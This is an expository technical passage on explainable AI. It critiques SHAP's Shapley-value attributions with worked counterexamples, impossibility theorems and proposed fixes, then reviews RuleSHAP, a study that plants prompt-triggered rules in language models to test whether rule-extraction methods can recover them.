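A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. The Anchors method searches for approximately sufficient sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

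A minimal set isn't always the smallest one. Suppose a model outputs 1 when A is true or when B and C are both true, and all three are true. Then {A} and {B, C} are both minimal, so all three features are relevant. If only the smallest set counted, B and C would be irrelevant. The distinction doesn't affect the counterexamples below, because a feature in no minimal set can't be in a smallest one either. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) makes this point about its own examples.

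*Explainability is Not a Game*, a magazine article on this research, cites a proof that the relevant features are also exactly those that appear in at least one minimal set of features whose values could be altered to change the prediction. An irrelevant feature is therefore never necessary, either to keep the prediction or to change it.

### The function "x1 or x2"

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income ($x_1=1$) or a guarantor ($x_2=1$), and all four combinations are equally common. An applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the input (1, 0), gets the loan. The high income is enough for approval by itself, and the lack of a guarantor is not, so the only minimal sufficient set is {$x_1$}, and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

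| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 |
| $x_2=0$ | 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

The features are independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.375,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.125.$$

The irrelevant feature gets a negative score. This is still the smaller of the two scores, so a reader who looked only at the top feature would correctly identify the relevant one.

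### A relevant feature with a score of zero

In other cases the ranking is wrong too. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it outputs 1.5 if $x_2=1$ and −0.5 if $x_2=0$. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and {$x_1$} is again the only minimal sufficient set. The average output is 0.75. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output to 1, while learning $x_2$ first raises it to 1.25, so that $x_1$ then has to bring it back down:

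$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

The only relevant feature scores zero, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

The relevant feature $x_1$ scores exactly zero only for particular output values. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* gives the scores for any model of this shape. If the output is $\alpha$ when $x_1=1$, $\beta$ at (0, 1) and $\gamma$ at (0, 0), then $\phi_1=\alpha/2-3\beta/8-\gamma/8$ and $\phi_2=(\beta-\gamma)/8$. With $\beta=1.5$ and $\gamma=-0.5$, $x_1$ scores 0 when $\alpha=1$ but 0.05 when $\alpha=1.1$. The ranking is wrong over a much wider range, with the irrelevant feature $x_2$ outranking $x_1$ for every $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

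*Explainability is Not a Game* describes a hypothetical model that predicts how many extracurricular activities each college student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, the prediction depends on household and field of study, and it is 0 for anyone in the sciences. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, but its exact Shapley value is 0. The urban household gets 0.08 and the field of study −0.5, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They also describe continuous models of two numerical features with the same fault, where the scores are 0 and 0.5. In these models, relevance depends on a chosen tolerance, the largest change in output that counts as no change.

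These models output several different numbers, but the fault also appears when the output is only 0 or 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* gives a function of four features. If $x_3=0$, it returns 1 only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. If $x_3=1$, it returns $x_1$ when $x_4=0$ and $x_2$ when $x_4=1$. At the input (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is 0, and the minimal sufficient sets are {$x_1,x_2$} and {$x_2,x_4$}.

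| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | yes | −0.125 |
| $x_2$ | yes | −0.333 |
| $x_3$ | no | 0.083 |
| $x_4$ | yes | 0 |

The Shapley value of $x_4$ is zero because each increase in the Shapley sum is offset by a decrease of the same size and weight. For example, if we already know that $x_1=0$, learning that $x_4=1$ raises the expected output from 1/8 to 1/4, because the output may then not depend on $x_1$. If we know that $x_2=0$ instead, learning that $x_4=1$ lowers the expected output from 1/8 to 0.

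In another function from the same paper, an irrelevant feature gets the highest score. The output is 1 when $x_4=1$ and exactly two of the first three features are 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and the first three features alone guarantee this. They score −0.12 each, and $x_4$ scores 0.17.

### How often it happens

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and return 0 or 1. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which gives 1,048,576 predictions to explain.

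| What happened | Share of functions with at least one case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature scored above or below zero | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scored zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| A relevant feature scored zero and an irrelevant one did not | 3.96% | 5,728 |

The middle column makes the problem look more common than it is, because it counts a function even if the problem occurs on only one of its 16 inputs. The last column better reflects the risk for a single prediction. Even if each case came from a different prediction, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most 10 per cent of predictions, and the worst combination, in the last row, occurred in at most 0.55 per cent.

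These figures also don't measure how often the problem occurs in trained models, which are not a random draw from all possible functions. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1 to 59.4 per cent of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half on three of the six. Wrong rankings can be common in trained trees, but no relevant feature scored exactly zero, so that error seems to be rare.

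*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features, but the proof gives little information about how common they are. For the combination in the last row of the table, the proof guarantees only two functions with four features, although the enumeration found 2,592. With six features, it guarantees 14 out of about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible functions.

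The same experiments revealed a separate problem with the SHAP software. On the six datasets, it ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs, and for more than 70 per cent of inputs it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. Counting misordered pairs treats a swap of two nearly equal scores the same as a swap of two very different ones, so it doesn't measure how large the errors were. Still, a user of the software may get a misleading ranking even where the exact values would not have misled them.

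### Changing the value function

The group's diagnosis changed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an early version of the magazine article, called the use of Shapley values in explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that the sum includes sets of features it should leave out. By the time of *The Explanation Game* (2025), the group attributed the problem solely to the value function $v$ and held that the Shapley formula could be kept.

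Létoffé and colleagues proposed two replacements for the expected output. The milder one is the probability that the output stays the same when only the features in $S$ are fixed:

$$v_s(S)=P\bigl(f(X)=f(x)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr).$$

The modified version needs only the ordinary SHAP software, run on a replacement model that outputs 1 when the original model's prediction matches the one under study and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in all, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version did so in none. But the replacement changes nothing if the original model already outputs only 0 or 1 and the prediction under study is 1. For example, the scores for "x1 or x2" at (1, 0) are still 0.375 and −0.125.

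The stricter version asks only whether the set is sufficient:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A feature now earns credit only in the orders where adding it completes a sufficient set. Political scientists use the same calculation, called the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score under $v_a$ is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the "$x_1$ or $x_2$" example, the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In the four-feature example, they are 1/6 for $x_1$, 2/3 for $x_2$, 0 for $x_3$ and 1/6 for $x_4$. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also develops related scores from a second voting index, the Banzhaf index.

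The repaired scores, computed under $v_a$, are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They also don't reflect the size of an effect. Take the model $f=100x_1+x_2$ with two yes-or-no features at the input (1, 1). Both features must be fixed to guarantee an output of exactly 101, so each scores 1/2, whereas the ordinary Shapley values are 50 and 0.5. If the analyst tolerates a change of 1 in the output, the repaired scores become 1 and 0.

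The repaired scores are also harder to compute. For a class of logical circuits that includes decision trees with yes-or-no features, fast algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired scores is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their software, nuSHAP, therefore samples random orders of the features. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, counting a set of features as sufficient if no row in the sample matches the input being explained on those features but has a different output.

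The second shortcut has the same problem with sparse data that Sundararajan and Najmi found in conditional SHAP. If an applicant's income is unique in the sample, income alone passes as sufficient, even if the model ignores it.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average agreement was 0.84 for iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 for adults' incomes, and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools have essentially no correlation, which is fair for the larger datasets but less so for the small ones. The comparison shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better because nobody knows which features are relevant in these models.

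### Two different questions

One defense of Shapley values is that they measure shifts in the expected output, which sufficiency ignores. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves point out that adding a feature to an already sufficient set contributes nothing to the Shapley sum, so a feature's score comes entirely from the sets that don't yet guarantee the prediction.

In the loan example, the guarantor's −0.125 comes from a single step. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant expects approval with probability 0.75, and should lower this to 0.5 on learning that there is no guarantor. This drop correctly reflects that the bank's model takes guarantors into account. The guarantor is "irrelevant" only in the sense that this applicant didn't need one.

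Shapley values, unlike relevance, also depend on how likely each input is. If a share $p$ of applicants have high incomes and a share $q$ have guarantors, independently of each other, the guarantor's score is $-q(1-p)/2$. When 95 per cent have high incomes and half have guarantors, it shrinks to −0.0125. Relevance ignores these shares because a sufficient set has to guarantee the result for every possible combination of the other features, so one combination that never occurs in practice can stop a set from being sufficient.

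Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier advocates of Shapley values, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. They take the counterexamples to contradict this claim. But learning about the guarantor changes the expected output, so the zero-score property of Shapley values doesn't cover this case.

The reply works well for irrelevant features with nonzero scores, but less well for relevant features with a score of zero. In the four-feature function, a score of zero for $x_4$ is at least defensible, because changing $x_4$ alone leaves the output at 0. In the honours student example, honours status also scores zero, but without it the prediction would fall from 1 to 0. A reader who took that zero to mean "no effect" would be wrong under the most ordinary meaning of importance, that changing the feature changes the output.

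### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this kind of misreading isn't limited to small, contrived classifiers. Their main theorem concerns questions about how the output responds to small changes in one feature from its current value, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. It applies to attribution methods that have both completeness (the scores add up to the output's distance from the baseline) and linearity (in a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone). Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP have both. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated, since it gives credit to $x_2$ in the model $f=x_1$, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

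The theorem also requires the feature to take a continuous range of values and the baseline to include some values outside the small range in question. The class of possible models must include functions that show any of the behaviors the user wants to distinguish inside that range and continue as straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

A one-feature model shows why the scores fail in this case. Suppose the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, the input is 0, and the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases from −0.2 to 0.2.

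1. Take one model that equals $x$ in this range and another that equals $-x$. The first rises and the second falls. Both output 0 at the input.
2. Outside the range, subtract $3.125\,(|x|-0.2)$ from both. This leaves their behaviour inside the range untouched, but lowers the average output of each from 0 to −1.
3. By completeness, the score is the output at the input minus the average output, so it is $0-(-1)=1$ for both models.
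4. Anyone who sees only the score of 1 has to give the same answer for both. If they say "rising" with probability $r$, they are right about the first model with probability $r$ and about the second with probability $1-r$.

The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Replacing 3.125 with another number can produce any other score, so the same problem arises for every score. The argument also works with more features if the model depends on only one of them, because linearity reduces its score to the one-feature case. In statistical terms, the theorem is that sensitivity and specificity, the two rates of correct answers, can't add up to more than 1.

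This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that half of all conclusions drawn from SHAP are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average over a very simple family of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For the input 1 and certain baselines, the sign of the score didn't match the sign of the slope in between a quarter and half of the models.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. One task was to tell from the score whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

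Part of the failure on the first task comes from the experiment's assumption that a high score means raising the feature would raise the output. But when a feature is below its average, its SHAP score and its slope have opposite signs even in a linear model. In such a model, dividing the score by the feature's difference from its average would recover the slope exactly. Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, which fits this explanation because no input lies below the minimum. The second task used only the size of the score, so its results are better evidence that the scores lack the needed information.

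Besides linear models, the theorem also doesn't apply to "x1 or x2" and the other yes-or-no classifiers, whose features have no continuous range. A Shapley value still describes what it is defined to describe, the distance from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes.

Users can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. Suppose the output can never change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature. If some change of up to $\delta$ in the feature moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$, then $n$ random queries detect this with probability

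$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm. For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a probability of 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries.

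## Rule extraction and SHAP on rules planted in language models

Huang and Marques-Silva checked every possible input to their small classifiers, which is impossible with a language model. Testers can instead plant a rule in a language model and see which methods find it. Sovrano did this in a 2025 study, revised in 2026. It compares SHAP with methods that look for rules describing a model's behaviour as a whole, unlike Anchors and LORE, which explain one prediction at a time.

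### The planted conditions

Five language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1) explained thousands of topics related to climate action, health and gender equality. Before the test, each model had scored every topic from 1 to 5 on properties such as how common it is on the web. During the test, a small program looked up these scores and, if they met a condition, added an instruction to the model's prompt.

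| Set | Condition | Instruction | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | commonality at most 4 | write one short sentence (otherwise several paragraphs) | 3 |
| Conjunctive | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3 | write several paragraphs | 5 in all |
| | positivity at least 4 | use a subjective, sceptical tone | |
| Non-convex | both conjunctive conditions, and interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 | as above, and use convoluted language for the last condition | 6 |

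Each pair consists of a condition and one measured effect on the answer. There are 14 pairs per model, or 70 in all.

Some models followed the instructions better than others. Distance correlation measures how strongly two quantities are related, including in nonlinear ways, from 0 for no relation to 1. The distance correlation between interdisciplinarity and text difficulty was 0.85 for the larger Llama but only 0.06 for the smaller one. The rule had almost no effect on the smaller model, so no method could be expected to find it there.

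### How topics and answers became numbers

SHAP and the rule methods need a table of numbers, so Sovrano had to convert both the topics and the answers to numbers. Each model proposed its own topics. After he removed near-duplicates, each model had between 4,180 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 10,544 (the smaller Llama) topics left. The input features were each topic's scores on 11 properties, including positivity, technical complexity and social controversy.

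Seven numbers describe each answer. Software computes four of them: length in characters, subjectivity, sentiment, and the Gunning fog index, which estimates how hard a text is to read. For the other three, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how much the answer overloads the reader with information, how much it oversimplifies, and how slanted its framing of the topic is.

Suppose one of the topics, the use of micro-algae to absorb carbon dioxide, scores 2 for commonality and 3 for positivity. This meets the first conjunctive condition, so the program prompts for several paragraphs and the answer might run to 2,400 characters. A similar topic with a commonality of 4 doesn't meet the condition and might get 300 characters. The explanation methods receive only the 11 scores and the length. From thousands of such rows, they should recover the rule that answers are longer when commonality is at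 most 2 and positivity is at least 3.

### RuleFit

Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced RuleFit in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It first trains many small decision trees to predict the output. Every node below the root of a tree then becomes a rule, made up of the conditions on the path that leads to it. A tree that tests whether commonality is at most 2, and then whether positivity is at least 3, gives four rules:

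1. commonality at most 2
2. commonality above 2
3. commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3
4. commonality at most 2 and positivity below 3

Each rule $r_k$ is 1 for the topics that meet its conditions and 0 for the rest. RuleFit predicts the output with a weighted sum of the rules and the original features:

$$F(x)=a_0+\sum_k a_k r_k(x)+\sum_j b_j x_j.$$

It chooses the coefficients by LASSO, a regression that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

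$$\sum_t\bigl(y_t-F(x_t)\bigr)^2+\lambda\Bigl(\sum_k|a_k|+\sum_j|b_j|\Bigr),$$

where $y_t$ is the output for topic $t$. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those rules. Friedman and Popescu found that it typically removed 80 to 90 per cent of the terms. They rank the remaining rules by

$$I_k=|a_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)},$$

where $s_k$ is the share of cases that meet the rule. The square root is largest when half of the cases do.

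In the RuleFit paper's own test, the method was good at finding the relevant features. The data had 5,000 cases and 100 features, only eight of which affected the output. RuleFit kept 351 terms, and the six most important used only relevant features. None of the 92 irrelevant features had more than 5 per cent of the importance of the relevant ones. But most of the formula that generated the output was smooth, and that part had no thresholds to recover. The top rule, that $x_6$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, only approximated the term $2\sin^2(\pi x_6)$. Sovrano's test is stricter because it requires the exact condition.

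Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) point out in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* that RuleFit can miss an exact condition because each rule starts at the root of its tree. A path with three conditions gives RuleFit three rules, containing the first condition, the first two, and all three. If the tree tests an unnecessary feature first, every rule further down includes that feature. To fix this, they use all seven combinations of the three conditions.

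### What RuleSHAP changes

Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP to steer RuleFit towards important features. (Spadaccini and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which goes in the opposite direction by fitting rules first and computing Shapley values from them.)

RuleSHAP begins by computing Shapley values for every topic. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute Shapley values of feature $i$ over all topics, the feature's weight is

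$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i+\sigma_i}{\sum_j(\mu_j+\sigma_j)}.$$

Adding the standard deviation to the mean favors features that matter a lot for a few topics. A feature that scores 1 for a tenth of the topics and 0 for the others has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its total of 0.4 is higher than that of a feature that always scores 0.25.

RuleSHAP's first change is to how the trees are built. It uses XGBoost, a tree-building program, and has it draw about one feature at random for each level of a tree, with probability proportional to the feature's weight. With 11 equal weights, the first two levels would test commonality and positivity in only 1.7 per cent of trees. If those two features each had a weight of 0.3, this would rise to 18 per cent.

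The second change is to the LASSO penalty. RuleSHAP minimizes

$$\frac12\sum_t\Bigl(y_t-\sum_k a_k r_k(x_t)\Bigr)^2+\alpha\sum_k\frac{|a_k|}{\bar w_k},$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the average weight of the features in rule $k$. Suppose commonality and positivity each have a weight of 0.3 and the other nine features share the remaining 0.4 equally. Adding one of the nine to a rule on commonality and positivity raises the penalty by 40 per cent, which discourages the unnecessary condition.

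This works only if SHAP gives the true triggers high weights. If the trigger is one of the nine underrated features, adding commonality to the rule lowers the penalty by about three quarters, which favours a rule with an unnecessary condition.

RuleSHAP also ranks its rules by $|a_k|$ alone, so that rules which apply to few topics don't drop down the list. In Friedman and Popescu's test, for example, the top two rules had coefficients of 0.57 and 0.79 but were almost equal in importance, because they applied to 49 and 15 per cent of cases. RuleSHAP would put the second rule clearly ahead.

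### How many planted rules each method found

Sovrano scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank. At rank 1, this is the share of pairs for which the method's top rule matched. RuleFit scored 0.314 (22 of the 70 pairs), RuleSHAP 0.571 (40 pairs) and ordinary decision trees 0. The table also gives results for RuleSHAP with one or both of its changes removed.

| Method | One feature | Conjunctive | Non-convex | All pairs | Average number of rules |
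|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 951 |
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.314 | 1,771 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.571 | 1,551 |
| RuleSHAP without weighted penalty | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.471 | 2,076 |
| RuleSHAP without weighted sampling | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.186 | 1,864 |
| RuleSHAP without either | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.186 | 2,732 |

The trees may have learned something despite scoring zero. A rule from a single tree is the whole path to one of its leaves, and these trees had hundreds of leaves. A short condition such as "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3" would therefore be split among many longer rules, none of which matches it.

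Most of RuleSHAP's gain comes from the weighted sampling. The weighted penalty alone removed about a third of the rules but did not change the score. Combined with weighted sampling, it added seven matches. The penalty can only choose among rules that the trees have already produced, which probably explains why it improves the score only with the sampling.

However, comparing RuleSHAP with a version without weighted sampling overstates how much SHAP helps. That version still draws one feature per level, but at random, and it does worse than RuleFit, whose trees can consider every feature at each split. RuleFit is therefore the fairer baseline. RuleSHAP gained 18 matches over RuleFit, compared with 27 over the unweighted version.

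Looking further down the lists helps little. Giving partial credit for matches in second to tenth place raises RuleSHAP's score only to about 0.62 and RuleFit's to 0.37. An auditor who doesn't find the planted rule at the top is unlikely to find it in the next nine places, and the lists continue for hundreds more rules.

### How much of RuleSHAP's lead is secure?

RuleSHAP matched or beat RuleFit on every language model, and Sovrano reports that the overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003 at rank 1). But the 70 pairs come from four conditions repeated across effects and models, so they aren't 70 independent tests.

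Only one of the six pairs in the non-convex set tests the interdisciplinarity condition, which is non-convex because it includes 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 or 4. The other five pairs come from the conjunctive set, so the scores mostly show how well each method finds the conditions in that set when the model has to follow an additional instruction.

A single tree path limits each feature to one interval, so it can't express the condition with gaps. RuleSHAP still got credit for matching that condition on GPT-4o, where it matched all six pairs whose effects software can compute. A match for this pair must therefore mean that it found part of the condition, such as an interdisciplinarity of exactly 3.

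A larger concern is that most of RuleSHAP's lead comes from effects that a language model rated. These account for 40 of the 70 pairs.

| Effect measured by | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Software (30 pairs) | 17 matches (0.57) | 22 matches (0.73) |
| A language model's rating (40 pairs) | 5 matches (0.13) | 18 matches (0.45) |

The ground truth is weaker for the rated effects. For example, the instruction asks for a short sentence, and the test assumes that the oversimplification rating will change under the same condition, which may not happen. Ratings for slanted framing followed subjectivity closely (rank correlation 0.80), and ratings for information overload followed length (0.60), but ratings for oversimplification had no correlation above 0.36 with any computed measure. Sovrano therefore treats the ratings as supplementary. RuleSHAP still leads on the computed effects, but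 by five matches out of 30.

RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit may also come partly from how it was designed. Sovrano added the standard deviation to the feature weights because this gave SHAP the best scores on the planted rules, better than the mean or the maximum. Sovrano then used the same rules to compare RuleSHAP with RuleFit, which had no such adjustment. Planting new conditions after fixing the weights would show how much of the advantage remains.

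Some rules that count as errors may be true of the model. Among the six top rules for the length of GPT-4o's answers, the first correctly links uncommon, positive topics to longer answers. Another includes the condition that interdisciplinarity is exactly 3. The planted instruction for such topics requires only convoluted language, but convoluted answers are probably longer too. The models also had unplanted tendencies. For example, GPT-4o wrote longer answers about common topics when no rule was planted, whereas the conjunctive condition requires long answers about uncommon ones. A method that ranks such a tendency first loses points, even though the model does behave that way.

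### SHAP's scores answer an easier question

Sovrano also tested whether SHAP ranks a feature from the planted condition first. SHAP scored 0.40 on the one-feature set, 0.40 on the conjunctive set and 0.37 on the non-convex set. RuleFit scored 0.40, 0.32 and 0.27, so SHAP appears slightly better.

The scores aren't directly comparable, because SHAP only has to identify a feature, while a rule method has to identify the right features and the right thresholds. A random ranking of 11 features would put any given feature first 9 per cent of the time. There are 3,520 ways to combine one-sided thresholds on two different features, so a random guess would almost never match a conjunctive rule. RuleFit's 0.32 is therefore much further above chance than SHAP's 0.40.

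The scores also cover different numbers of pairs. SHAP's totals for each model are consistent with 12 pairs, only one of them from the one-feature set. Its 0.40 on that set therefore means that it ranked commonality first in two of five models. In the other three, commonality came second, fourth and seventh. It came seventh for the smaller Llama, where commonality and length had a distance correlation of only 0.15, so SHAP may have failed there because the instruction changed the answers so little.

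RuleFit could have taken the same test as SHAP, because Friedman and Popescu define a score for each feature as well as for each rule:

$$J_i=I_i+\sum_{k\,\ni\, i}\frac{I_k}{m_k}.$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of the feature's own linear term, and the sum runs over all rules that contain the feature. The formula divides each rule's importance equally among its $m_k$ features. A rule with the right features but a wrong threshold would get no credit under exact matching, but it would still raise those features' scores. Ranking RuleFit's features by $J_i$ would show whether SHAP is better at identifying triggers or just had the easier task.

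### Finding the rule or finding the topics it affects

Sovrano reports that most of the missed rules had the right effect or direction but at least one wrong feature or threshold. Exact recovery counts these near misses as complete failures. Functional fidelity instead measures whether the extracted rules apply to the same topics as the planted condition. It can be computed with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. One column records whether the planted condition holds for each topic, and the other records whether the extracted rule holds.

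For example, suppose that commonality and positivity are independent and all five scores are equally likely. The planted condition "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3" then holds for 24 per cent of topics.

| Extracted rule | Exact match | Share of topics it covers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| commonality at most 2, positivity at least 3 | yes | 24% | 1.00 |
| commonality at most 3, positivity at least 3 | no | 36% | 0.75 |
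| commonality at most 2 | no | 40% | 0.69 |
| positivity at least 3 | no | 60% | 0.46 |

A threshold that is off by one step lowers the correlation by a quarter, and leaving out positivity lowers it only slightly more. We therefore can't tell from a correlation of about 0.7 whether a method found both features.

On this measure, RuleSHAP and RuleFit nearly tie, with median correlations of 0.76 and 0.75. The medians presumably cover several of each method's top rules together, since RuleSHAP's first rule matched in more than half of the pairs. The near tie suggests that RuleFit often identified roughly the right topics but described them with the wrong conditions. RuleSHAP's main advantage would then be that it states the conditions more accurately, and it seems to find few behaviours that RuleFit misses entirely.

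Which measure to use depends on what the rule is for. A company that wants to add a correction to the affected answers needs to know which topics are affected, and either method would work about equally well. An auditor checking whether the model treats positive topics differently needs a rule that uses the right feature, because a rule based on another feature could give the wrong answer even if it covers nearly the same topics.

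Other studies confirm that the method that best reproduces a model's predictions may not be the one that best matches its use of variables. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods, including RuleFit, that replace a large collection of trees with a simpler model. They used 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark datasets. For numerical outcomes, SLIM was strongest overall at reproducing the predictions, but other methods did well at using the same variables as the original trees. In the classification simulations, the method that came closest to the original's use of variables picks the most typical tree from the collection.

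A model can also use the right features but get the form of their effects wrong. Spadaccini and colleagues tested RuleFit on data from a known formula in which two of the features, $x_4$ and $x_5$, have linear effects. RuleFit can represent these exactly with two linear terms, but its penalty removed those terms, leaving step-like rules to approximate the straight lines. Noise made up about 80 per cent of the variation in the outcome, so the test was hard, but realistic for the health data they had in mind.

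### SHAP without new queries

The SHAP results have another weakness, which also affects RuleSHAP because it uses SHAP's weights. SHAP normally changes some features and queries the model again. Here the features are a topic's scores, and nobody can lower its commonality from 4 to 1 while keeping the other ten scores the same. Sovrano therefore finds the existing topic whose scores are closest to the altered ones and uses the answer already recorded for it, picking at random if several are equally close.

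These substitutes may differ from the altered input in other ways. There are nearly 49 million possible combinations of 11 scores and at most 10,544 topics per model, so many altered inputs have no exact counterpart. If the closest topic differs in positivity as well as commonality, SHAP may attribute an effect of positivity to commonality.

Sovrano checked 24,576 of these substitutions. In about 23 per cent of them, several topics were equally close, and choosing one at random gave nearly the same result as averaging them, so the random choice adds little noise. The check doesn't measure the error from using a topic that isn't close enough, and he offers no formal limit on that error.

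Correlated features make the problem worse. The planted condition for subjectivity uses positivity, and the distance correlation between the two was between 0.73 and 0.90 in the conjunctive set. Negativity isn't part of the condition, but its correlation with subjectivity was still between 0.51 and 0.64, presumably because topics that score high on positivity tend to score low on negativity. Negativity therefore carries information about the answer although the program never uses it. With real topics as substitutes, SHAP can't fully separate features the program uses from features that are only correlated with the answer. RuleFit has the same difficulty because it also learns only from the recorded answers.

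### Choosing the features beforehand

The test gives every method a considerable advantage, because the 11 features include all three used in the planted conditions. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which features to score. If a model gave slanted answers whenever a topic involved a particular company, none of the 11 features would directly measure whether a topic involved that company. At best, the methods would return a rule about a related feature, such as social controversy.

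The program also applies its conditions to the same scores that the methods receive. In practice, a score is only an estimate of the property that influences the model, and it can change with the wording of the question. When Sovrano had 80 topics scored with differently worded prompts, the scores were identical 87.5 per cent of the time and almost always within one point of each other. But a one-point difference can move a topic across a threshold, so exact conditions would be harder to recover from a model that didn't use these scores.

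The five language models are old, the newest having come out in mid-2024. Their age matters less here than it would in a study of what language models can do, because the program determines when each condition applies. Newer models would probably follow the planted instructions more consistently, which would strengthen the effects and make the rules easier for all the methods to find. The scores could then rise, and the gap between RuleSHAP and RuleFit could widen or narrow.

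Sovrano also applied RuleSHAP to models with no planted rules. For the smaller Llama, he extracted rules from some of the topics and checked them on the rest, where the effects went in the predicted direction 97 per cent of the time on average. According to one rule, the model writes more subjectively about dense, uncommon and negative topics. When he told the model to be objective on the 173 topics that matched this rule, average subjectivity fell from 0.53 to 0.15. The same instruction would probably make answers about other topics more objective too, so the drop doesn't confirm that these properties cause the subjective tone. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses and testing them with targeted changes to the input.

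## Explanations from partial information and models built to mislead explainers

Sovrano couldn't alter a topic's scores and query the language model again, so he had to run SHAP on answers already recorded. Rule of Thumb (RoT), which Rawal and colleagues published in August 2026, is designed to work from only a table of a system's inputs and outputs. A feature counts as important if knowing its value helps predict the output when other features may be unknown.

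### One sum for every set of known features

RoT predicts the output $C(x)$ by adding up one contribution for each known feature:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\Bigr).$$

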